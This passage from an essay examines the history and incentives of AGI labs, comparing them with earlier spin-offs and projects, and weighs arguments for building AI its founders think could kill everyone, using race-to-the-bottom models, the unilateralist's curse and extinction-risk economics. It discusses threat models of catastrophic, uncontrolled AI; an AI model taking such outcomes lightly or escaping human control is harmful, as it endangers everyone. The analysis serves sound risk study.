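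This theory explains several patterns in the data. Better companies have more spin-offs, and those spin-offs do better, because the well-informed manager helps the parent before leaving it. Departures increase around the time of an acquisition or a change of chief executive, when managers often lose influence. In several industries, the spin-off rate rises until the parent is about 14 years old and then falls. The success of spin-offs is weaker support for the theory because, as Klepper and Thompson admit, they practically built it into the model by assuming that the person who leaves has the best information.

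### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

OpenAI doesn't fit the model well. Sutskever came from Google, but Altman, Musk and Brockman had never worked there. Google also hadn't turned down their idea, since it had bought DeepMind, which was already trying to build AGI. OpenAI's founders were afraid that Google would succeed at this, whereas the people who left Olds and Fairchild thought their employers were neglecting something valuable.

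Anthropic fits the theory much better. Its founders were senior people who had lost arguments about secrecy and who should get access to AGI. They had also lost influence in 2019, when Altman became OpenAI's chief executive and Microsoft its largest investor. Jaan Tallinn, who led their first funding round, had followed the debate about AI risk for more than a decade, so he could judge ideas that would have puzzled most investors. The model also implies that spin-offs tend to outperform their parents. On its first day of trading in November 2026, Anthropic's market value was well above the $1.25 trillion valuation that investors had just given OpenAI, though one share price is weak evidence.

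Anthropic's split from OpenAI differs from Klepper and Thompson's model in some details. In the model, companies tend to be doing worse than their peers when a spin-off leaves, as Fairchild was in 1968, but OpenAI had just produced GPT-3 and was two years away from ChatGPT. Klepper and Thompson also assume that managers report their beliefs honestly, whereas Anthropic's founders left largely because they thought Altman didn't. Finally, everyone in the model wants the company to be as valuable as possible. Amodei and Altman could have agreed about what would make OpenAI valuable and still disagreed about who could be trusted with it, in which case sharing more evidence wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

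Other spin-offs are started by people who still believe in an approach their employer is abandoning. Thompson and Chen (2011) point out in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology* that there have been many such founders. Safe Superintelligence is a good example, since Sutskever wanted a lab without products, as OpenAI had been in 2015. Anthropic fits less well, because its founders had helped to turn OpenAI into a business.

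Klepper and Thompson think spin-offs are mostly good for society because they let people test ideas that their bosses wrongly rejected. They suggest that governments might restrict contracts that stop employees from joining or starting a competitor, which California has long refused to enforce. Intel, itself a spin-off, went to great lengths to harass employees who left to start their own companies, according to their 2005 paper. But Klepper and Thompson deliberately leave competition between parent and spin-off out of their model. In the chip industry, more competition gave customers better and cheaper chips. If AGI is as dangerous as the founders of AI labs have said, each new spin-off also adds risk by giving the other labs a reason to hurry.

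### Ten votes a share

When Google went public in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, kept supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. Theirs had ten votes each, and the public's had one. If the holders of such shares own a fraction s of a company, they have a majority of the votes once

10s > 1 − s, or s > 1/11 ≈ 9.1 percent.

In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, Page told investors that he, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would have 37.6 percent of the votes, and that all Google's executives and directors together would have 61.4 percent. He cited the precedent of newspapers such as the New York Times, whose owners used shares with unequal voting rights to protect serious journalism from the pressure of quarterly results. Page argued that Google had a comparable responsibility to provide unbiased information. In the letter, which includes a section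 titled "Don't be evil", he also promised that Google would do good things for the world even at some cost in short-term profit.

Page was also open about his taste for risk. He said Google would fund projects with a 10 percent chance of earning a billion dollars, which is worth

0.1 × $1 billion = $100 million

on average. These were bets with shareholders' money, and he warned the shareholders about them in advance. He gave outsiders less attention, mentioning only that some people had privacy concerns about advertising in Gmail, and that he believed Gmail protected their privacy.

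Founders with voting control can protect a company's mission only if they use their votes. Page and Brin still held a majority of the votes at Google's parent company in 2021, when Google ended its talks with DeepMind about independence. They could have insisted on a different outcome but evidently didn't.

Mark Zuckerberg followed the same plan at Facebook, whose first outside investor was Peter Thiel. Zuckerberg owned 28 percent of the company when it filed to go public in 2012, according to eWeek, but controlled about 57 percent of the votes. His letter to investors in *Facebook IPO* (Zuckerberg, 2012) said that Facebook "was not originally created to be a company" and that it existed to make the world more open and connected. He explained the company's saying "Move fast and break things" as a warning against excessive caution, because he thought most growing companies fear making mistakes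 more than losing opportunities by being slow.

Facebook's slogan was "Move fast and break things" until 2014, when Zuckerberg replaced it with "Move fast with stable infrastructure". The original approach is often sensible for a website. Facebook's engineers could try thousands of versions at once and repair a broken page quickly, but they couldn't repair every kind of harm. In 2018 Facebook agreed with an outside report that it had done too little to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. AI companies reason similarly when they release a model early to learn from its failures, which works only as long as people can recover from those failures.

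Founder control is now common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, Lichtenberg reports, citing figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Technology companies with multiple share classes have also beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That doesn't show that founder control improves companies, because the founders of the most promising companies can demand the best terms. These returns also measure only how investors fared.

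Anthropic separated founders' control from their share ownership more than Google did. A Google founder who sold enough shares would lose control. Anthropic's founders can each give away 98 percent of their stock and keep their say in the founders' joint vote. This weakens the profit motive, which is good if the profit motive makes founders careless. They could also control the company after they had little of their own money at stake.

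### Companies that planned to change the law

Uber, which Garrett Camp and Travis Kalanick founded in 2009, offered taxi rides through a phone app in cities that limited the number of licensed taxis. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) defines its title term as pursuing a business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Older companies lobbied too, but usually to protect a business that was already legal. Regulatory entrepreneurs start in a legal gray area, try to grow "too big to ban", and then ask their customers to pressure politicians.

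In a draft of the same article, Barry and Pollman (2016) describe one example, Uber's 2015 fight with New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, who wanted to limit the company's growth. Uber offered free rides to a protest at City Hall. It also added a "de Blasio" button to its app that claimed to show the wait for a car under his plan, which was always 25 minutes, and then directed users to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan, but the city imposed a cap in 2018.

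Uber put its investors' money at risk, but also that of taxi owners who had borrowed heavily to buy licenses, and the price of those licenses collapsed. Some legal scholars are fairly sympathetic to Uber's tactic of breaking the law. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) finds "overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback" in it, since a popular service can show legislators that a rule is out of date. But Uber's customers could show their support by pressing a button, and taxi owners had no similar way to be heard.

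AGI founders knew this approach well. Barry and Pollman's examples include Musk's Tesla, which fought state laws requiring carmakers to sell through dealers, and Airbnb, which Y Combinator had funded. But no law prohibited AGI, and Altman and others asked for regulation while they built it. The closest parallel is how the companies got their training data. They copied enormous numbers of books and articles while courts were still deciding whether this was legal, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. By then hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, which makes a ban hard to imagine.

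### When the product can hurt people

Faulty blood tests can injure people, which faulty websites rarely do. Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised to run a full range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. She raised more than $700 million. According to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), the company's machine could do only a few of the tests, and Theranos ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' equipment. Holmes also claimed that revenue would exceed $100 million in 2014, but it was a little over $100,000.

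Holmes had supervoting shares, so the other shareholders couldn't remove her. She gave up control in a settlement with the SEC, the US investment regulator, without admitting or denying the charges. The settlement barred her from profiting from a sale of Theranos until investors had got back more than $750 million. Theranos had voided two years of results from its own machines and paid $4.65 million in refunds to customers in Arizona. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of the charges involving patients.

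Theranos was dangerous because its product didn't work, whereas the worst fears about AGI concern a product that works extremely well. In both cases, though, the law protects investors more than other people exposed to the danger. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg notes, although Mowshowitz thinks it played the danger down considerably. American law requires companies to give such warnings to potential investors, but people who would never buy shares face the same existential risk and have no choice about accepting it.

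### Where the language of liberation came from

In the early 1960s many American students associated computers with the army and large bureaucracies. In 1964 protesters at Berkeley hung computer punch cards around their necks to show how the university treated them. By the 1990s *Wired* magazine presented computers as a route to personal freedom. The historian Fred Turner explains this change in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), mainly through the career of Stewart Brand.

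Brand started the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968 to recommend tools to people who were leaving the cities for communes. It opened with the line "We are as gods and might as well get good at it." Turner calls these people New Communalists and distinguishes them from the protesters of the New Left, who wanted to win political power. The New Communalists hoped that better tools and changed minds would make politics unnecessary. Most of their communes soon failed, but Brand brought this hope to the computer industry. He helped organize a conference for hackers in 1984 and started the WELL, an influential online forum, the next year. Some of its members later wrote for *Wired*.

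In his 2012 letter, Zuckerberg described hackers as idealists and expected that giving people the power to share would make governments more responsive. In his 2015 proposal for OpenAI, Altman also promised to empower individuals, but he wanted five entrepreneurs and investors to decide what that meant. Turner's history helps explain how someone could propose both without noticing a conflict, since people who believe a tool frees its users may not think much about who governs it.

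Similar words don't prove that Altman got his ideas from Brand, and the counterculture explains only the hopeful part of what AGI founders say. Brand's readers weren't afraid that their tools would kill them, and the founders turned to nuclear physics to talk about that fear.

### The Manhattan Project

Altman asked Musk in 2015 about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Hassabis had imagined something similar for DeepMind. The original Manhattan Project was the American government's program to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion today. The army ran it with taxpayers' money, the scientists received salaries but no shares, and the president decided how to use the bomb.

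AGI founders resemble the Manhattan Project physicists in some ways. The physicists also feared that someone worse would get there first, and the technology they were working on could destroy cities. But they were racing a wartime enemy at the request of their elected government. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI in peacetime, on their own initiative, to build AGI before Google, another American company.

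Government control didn't keep outsiders safe, because even an accountable government can hide a project from voters and harm people who have no vote. The army tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico in July 1945 without warning people who lived nearby, and Congress didn't extend compensation for radiation exposure to them until 2025. The two bombs dropped on Japan killed well over 100,000 people.

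The physicists also considered whether their work might end the world. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it almost certainly couldn't, and a later report by Teller and two colleagues supported his conclusion. They could work this out because they understood how a nuclear reaction gains and loses energy, but nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

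The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not close to having a bomb. He spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. He couldn't have built a safer bomb of his own even if he had wanted to, because only a government could pay for the factories and get the uranium. When Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI over moral objections, they raised $124 million from private investors within months and used it to build another lab.

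### Asilomar

Biologists were more cautious when they learned to join DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s. Some worried about accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. Paul Berg of Stanford postponed one of his experiments, which would have placed DNA from a tumor virus into a common gut bacterium. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain work. The following February, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed that most experiments could resume, with stricter containment for riskier ones, and that a few should wait.

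The 1975 Asilomar recommendations on recombinant DNA research worked partly because almost nobody was making money from the field yet. Most of the scientists worked at universities and relied on a few funders. In 1976 the main American funder, the National Institutes of Health, made the recommendations mandatory for anyone who took its money. The rules didn't bind private companies such as Genentech, the biotechnology company that Herbert Boyer co-founded that April, fourteen months after the meeting. Boyer had signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause on some of the experiments. In 2008 Paul Berg, who had helped organize the meeting, wrote in *Nature* that scientists need to agree on precautions early, because it will be too late once corporate researchers dominate a field.

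The biologists at Asilomar also faced an easier problem than it seemed at the time. Most of the feared accidents never happened, and the biologists left out harder subjects, such as biological weapons. We can therefore learn less from their success about a technology that turns out to be as dangerous as people feared.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn co-founded, brought AI researchers to the same conference center. They drew up 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis, Musk and Altman all endorsed the list. But it included no pause, and nobody could enforce it. About two years later, Hassabis turned down an OpenAI executive's proposal for that kind of cooperation.

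The best time for an AI version of the 1974 pause was probably around 2010, when DeepMind was nearly alone and had no product to protect. But most AI researchers then thought that worrying about AGI was silly, so there was no consensus to act on. By the time many changed their minds, the companies employed a large share of them.

### What is old and what is new

AGI companies inherited a good deal from Silicon Valley. Senior employees have been leaving to compete with their bosses since 1957, and Google's founders used supervoting shares and an appeal to the public good to keep control of the company in 2004. Doing these things in 2026 is therefore not a sign of an unusual ideology.

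Founders rarely build a product because they are afraid of it. Larry Page and Mark Zuckerberg feared losing opportunities, not what would happen if search or social networks succeeded. Weapons makers come closest. Richard Gatling, who invented an early machine gun, wrote in 1877 that he had hoped it would save lives by making large armies unnecessary. But he thought his gun would do good if it worked as intended, and he didn't warn that it might kill everyone.

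The amount of capital is new too. Fairchild's $1.38 million was worth about $16 million in today's money. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it went public, which is

$141 billion ÷ $16 million ≈ 8,800

times as much, and about four times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put its future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, raised $75 billion in a single share sale that June, according to Ruwitch (2026), in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*. Google, by comparison, had raised only about $26 million from private investors before it went public. A company that needs this much money has less freedom to slow down, whatever its founders believe.

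OpenAI's beginning as a nonprofit is also unusual, though not unique. Since 2005, the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation has owned the company behind the Firefox browser. But Mozilla never had to raise billions of dollars from investors, so its structure faced far less pressure. DeepMind and Anthropic were for-profit companies from the start.

| Case and founders | Who paid at first | Who bore the risk | Mission claimed | Who kept control |
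|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (1942), US government | Taxpayers | Civilians in Japan and near the test site | Build a bomb before Germany | The army and the president |
| Fairchild (1957), eight researchers | A camera company | The camera company; later, neighbors of a plant | Better silicon transistors | The camera company |
| Google (1998), Page and Brin | Private investors | Investors; users' privacy | Free and unbiased information | Founders and executives |
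| Theranos (2003), Holmes | Private investors | Investors and patients | Better blood tests | Holmes, until 2018 |
| Facebook (2004), Zuckerberg and classmates | Thiel, then venture firms | Investors, users and bystanders | A more open and connected world | Zuckerberg |
| Uber (2009), Camp and Kalanick | The founders, then venture firms | Investors and taxi owners | Easier travel | Kalanick, until investors forced him out in 2017 |
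| DeepMind (2010), Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman | Thiel's firm and others | Investors; possibly everyone | Solve intelligence | Google, since 2014 |
| OpenAI (2015), Altman, Musk and others | Donors | Donors, then investors; possibly everyone | AI that benefits humanity | A nonprofit board, at least formally |
| Anthropic (2021), seven former OpenAI employees | Tallinn and other private investors | Investors; possibly everyone | Safe AI for humanity's long-term benefit | The founders and a trust |

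## Can it be rational to build a technology one thinks could kill everyone?

In early June 2015, less than two weeks after proposing a new AI lab to Musk, Altman told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) also reports him saying that if he were president, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. The first remark was at least partly a joke, according to *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (Shin, 2023). It's poor evidence of how likely Altman thought catastrophe was, but he clearly took the danger seriously.

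In July 2023, Dario Amodei guessed that things would go really well, but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong" (Fortune, 2023). On September 17, 2025, an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025).

Musk told an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024 that there was "some chance, which could be 10 to 20 percent, that it goes bad". When Senator Ted Cruz later asked him how likely AI was to annihilate humanity, he answered "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", within five to ten years. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* quotes both remarks. In 2025 he also called the future "80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome", according to Gigafact's *Elon Musk*, which implies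 the same odds of a bad outcome. That July he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to such an outcome, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

Some employees have been blunter. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon also claimed that many executives soften their language for the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he's right, the founders' public estimates of the risk are more likely to be too low than too high.

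### What the numbers can mean

These figures describe different events. Hubinger meant human extinction within ten years. Amodei gave no deadline, and things could go "really, really badly" without killing everyone. All the figures are degrees of belief rather than measured frequencies, because nobody has built a superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would accept a 10 percent risk from a plane or a drug. But uncertainty is not reassuring, since someone who can't tell whether a plane's chance of crashing is 1 percent or 50 percent has a good reason not to board it.

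Amodei has a better objection to reading the figures as simple odds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that good choices could make it very small. He rejects the comparison to rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

To decide whether starting a company is rational, a founder has to compare the risk of disaster if they start it with the risk if they don't. A founder who expects a 25 percent chance of disaster after starting the company might be acting well if the chance would otherwise be 40 percent, and very badly if it would otherwise be 5 percent. The risk estimates that founders have given publicly don't distinguish between these cases.

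### The argument for building it anyway

The founders' reasoning, which appears in Altman's 2015 email to Musk and in Anthropic's essays, depends on four claims:

1. Someone will build AGI whatever we do.
2. It matters who builds it.
3. We would build it more safely than the others.
4. Our joining won't speed up the race too much.

Suppose a rival working alone would bring a 10 percent risk of killing everyone. A more careful newcomer would bring a 5 percent risk and has an even chance of finishing first. If the newcomer enters, the overall risk is

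0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 5% = 7.5%.

Entry therefore makes everyone safer, unless competition leads the labs to hurry and the haste adds more than 2.5 percentage points. In general, if the rival's risk is r, the newcomer's risk is s, the newcomer's chance of finishing first is q and haste adds h, entry helps only when

q × (r − s) > h.

So it can be rational to build something that one thinks has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, even for a person who cares only about other people's safety. The argument is valid, but it is sensitive to small errors. The example assumes that the rival is certain to succeed. If the rival would build AGI with probability p, and the newcomer's arrival makes AGI certain, then staying out leaves a risk of p × 10 percent, which is lower than 7.5 percent whenever p is below 75 percent. If instead the rival has a 90 percent chance of succeeding alone and the newcomer's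 real risk is 8 percent rather than 5, the overall risk is 9 percent with or without the newcomer, and entry is harmful if it causes any haste.

### Would someone else have built it?

The claim that someone will build AGI anyway is much easier to defend now than when Altman made it in 2015. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who wrote in November 2026 that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also thought the American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one of these companies closed, the others would probably reach AGI only slightly later.

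But this is partly a result of the founders' own choices. DeepMind had hardly any competition in 2010. The claim that quitting wouldn't stop AGI is also only about one company acting alone. It could be true of each of six companies even if all six could stop AGI by quitting together.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

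### Would the newcomer be safer?

Developers make choices that affect other people's safety, such as how carefully to test a model, whether to block requests for help with biological weapons, and whether to hold a model back when something looks wrong. With today's models, a careless company could do more harm than a careful one.

It is less clear that care would be enough for superintelligence. Yudkowsky told Legg in 2008 that some unsolved problems would be fatal whoever built AGI first. If so, r and s in the formula are equal, and there is no benefit to offset the haste. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for caution, wrote in September 2026 that it didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

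In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint seems fair, and the point is crucial because Anthropic's case for existing depends on how much difference good work can make.

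Founders are also poor judges of how careful they are. Hassabis, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, and later Musk at xAI each trusted their own lab more than its rivals. At most one of these labs can be the safest, so most of these founders are wrong about their own.

For founding OpenAI to be rational, its founders also needed to be much safer than the rival they were trying to beat. In 2015 that was DeepMind, whose founders worried about human extinction and had made outside oversight a condition of selling the company to Google. If Musk and Altman compared themselves with a reckless Google, they probably overestimated how much safer they were.

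### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every founder is honest, unselfish and unbiased, the ones who go ahead will tend to be those who have underestimated the danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people, acting alone, can take an action that affects everyone.

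Suppose an action has a true value of −1, so the world would be better off without it. Each person estimates the value independently, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person goes ahead if their estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. The chance of that is about 16 percent, so each person has an 84 percent chance of correctly holding back. But the world avoids the mistake only if all of them hold back. With N people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

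1 − 0.841^N,

which comes to 16 percent for one person, 58 percent for five and 82 percent for ten. The group's average estimate gets more accurate as the group grows, but the most optimistic person decides, and that person's error gets larger.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm and would remind him of home. Rabbits soon overran the country. Many other people could have imported them before Austin did but hadn't.

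"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests several remedies. People can pool their evidence before acting. They can also allow for the curse by asking what the action is probably worth if everyone else has judged it a bad idea. If the true values of such actions also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, four people should each act only when their estimate is above 1, instead of above zero. Another remedy is for people to keep their own opinions but let a law, a vote or even an arbitrary member of the group decide. In the model, letting the tallest person decide works nearly as well as much more complicated methods.

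The unilateralist's curse is a good reason for anyone thinking of starting an AGI company to distrust their own optimism, but the model fits AGI companies imperfectly. It assumes that people's errors are independent, whereas the founders read the same books and talked to each other. If ten people all make the same error, the chance that at least one of them acts mistakenly is 16 percent, the same as for one person, rather than the 82 percent it would be if their errors were independent. The model also assumes that an action is worth the same whoever takes it, which the founders deny. The curse applies most directly to DeepMind, which went first. Later founders could answer that someone had already started and that they were trying to limit the damage.

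If only conscientious people follow this advice, those who worry most about being wrong will stay out and leave the field to people who don't worry. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which four countries agree to vote on a project to cool the climate while a fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. They doubt that the fifth country should get a vote, but denying it one wouldn't stop it. The remedies therefore work best when somebody can enforce them.

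They also consider the objection that progress often depends on mavericks. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. An essay on LessWrong, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends such people and notes that others tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop someone from acting. That is a fair warning, but a maverick's mistakes are usually limited. A scientist with a wrong theory wastes a career while other scientists carry on, whereas an AGI founder who is wrong in the way Hubinger fears would leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake.

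### Racing and cutting corners

The remaining claim is that a new competitor won't speed up AI development too much. Amodei concedes part of the objection to this, writing that Anthropic can influence its rivals most when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

Two years before OpenAI was founded, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled how competition could affect safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

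A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

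s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n).

If this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. More rivals and more hostility each make the teams less safe. A high μ makes them safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

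| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous here, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to gamble. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

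In this model, a team with no rivals would take full precautions because it would have nothing to gain by hurrying. The first competitor therefore creates all the danger it might have hoped to reduce. That result depends on the assumption that enough care removes the risk entirely. If a lone developer would be dangerous anyway, as the founders assume, a competitor could still reduce the risk.

The model's treatment of enmity (e) is harder for the founders to answer. They started new labs partly because they dreaded a particular rival's success, as OpenAI's founders dreaded DeepMind's. This dread means they have a high e, which gives them more reason to cut corners to stay ahead. The belief that persuades a careful person to enter the race therefore also makes it rational for that person to be less careful.

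Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust and agreeing on common aims. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that got close to AGI was a step in that direction. The model also omits regulators, customers who prefer reliable products, and the chance for labs to learn about safety from the AI systems they build. Amodei relies on these when he hopes for a "race to the top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says other companies then become much more interested in it. So competition can spread good practices, but this works best for precautions that are easy to adopt or popular. Under the model, a company will drop a precaution if it would lose its lead by keeping it.

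### How much risk could the benefits justify?

The founders' argument compares one risk with another. A different defense is that AGI could do so much good that some risk of extinction is worth taking. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones examined what determines whether the risk is worth taking. He calls his risk figures "completely made up".

Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for every year people use it. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and economists' estimates of what people will pay for safety put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times as much. Another year of AI therefore costs

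1% × 6 = 6 percent

of consumption in expected lost life, and gains 10 percent. Society should go ahead. As people get richer, though, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, and society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times consumption.

How long people should use AI depends on how quickly extra wealth stops adding to their satisfaction. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption, they should use it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a 33 percent chance of extinction. Economists often assume that satisfaction levels off faster, as measured by a number, γ, that equals 1 in the logarithmic case. With γ = 2, satisfaction has an upper limit, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

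If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the loss is 12 percent and the gain is still 10, so society should never start. Two people whose risk estimates differ by one percentage point can therefore disagree about whether to use AI for 40 years or shut it down at once.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which people face the whole risk when they switch the technology on. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting, depending on whether AI brings 10 percent growth or infinite consumption, and on whether it also halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

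| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but longer lives justify a large one. People who are already comfortable gain little from more money, whereas extra years of life directly offset the chance of losing the years they have.

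If Amodei's 25 percent referred to extinction, it would be far too high to accept for wealth alone when γ is 2 or 3, but just low enough if AI also doubled human lifespans. Amodei does emphasize medicine. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Jones's results would justify much less risk for a founder whose main promise is economic growth. Jones also points out that rich people should be less willing than poor people to risk their lives for higher living standards, and the founders are among the richest people alive.

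His calculations leave out the possibility of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. They also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think extinction is worse, because it also ends everything that could come later. In his model, a low discount rate, which gives future generations more weight, can lower or raise the acceptable risk. For infinite consumption with γ = 2, it lowers that risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI extends them, because future people would live longer too.

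Nick Bostrom has gone further. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if medicine could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds. Building superintelligence with a risk x of killing everyone increases their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

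which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom does not recommend a 97 percent gamble. When he accounts for safety research, he finds that waiting is often best, though usually for less than ten years. He suggests moving quickly to AGI, then pausing briefly before full use. His analysis counts only people alive now, whereas his 2003 argument counted future generations and could justify delays of millions of years. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the new position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Much of their disagreement is about whether people alive now have obligations to people who don't exist yet.

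### Nobody asked the patients

A heart patient chooses whether to have surgery, but a few AI companies are preparing to risk the lives of eight billion people who haven't made a comparable choice. A surgeon who operated without asking would be doing something seriously wrong, even if the operation were a good bet for the average patient. The people exposed to the risk from AI would include children, people who reject the idea of living for centuries, and people who judge the odds differently.

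Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem in their paper on the unilateralist's curse. If two of the three people able to take an action approve of it, they can claim a majority, even if millions of others would suffer the consequences and object. Letting everyone affected vote might be fairer. Counting only those able to act also biases the result, because people who thought the project was a bad idea never acquired the ability. A vote among the heads of AI labs, for example, would exclude Yudkowsky because he decided not to build AI until he knew how to make it safe.

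One good reply from defenders of the labs is that stopping also affects people who haven't agreed to it. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and a ban on superintelligence might deny some of them a cure. But most moral traditions distinguish between failing to rescue someone and putting them in danger, and dying of cancer doesn't mean a person has agreed to let a company risk their children's lives.

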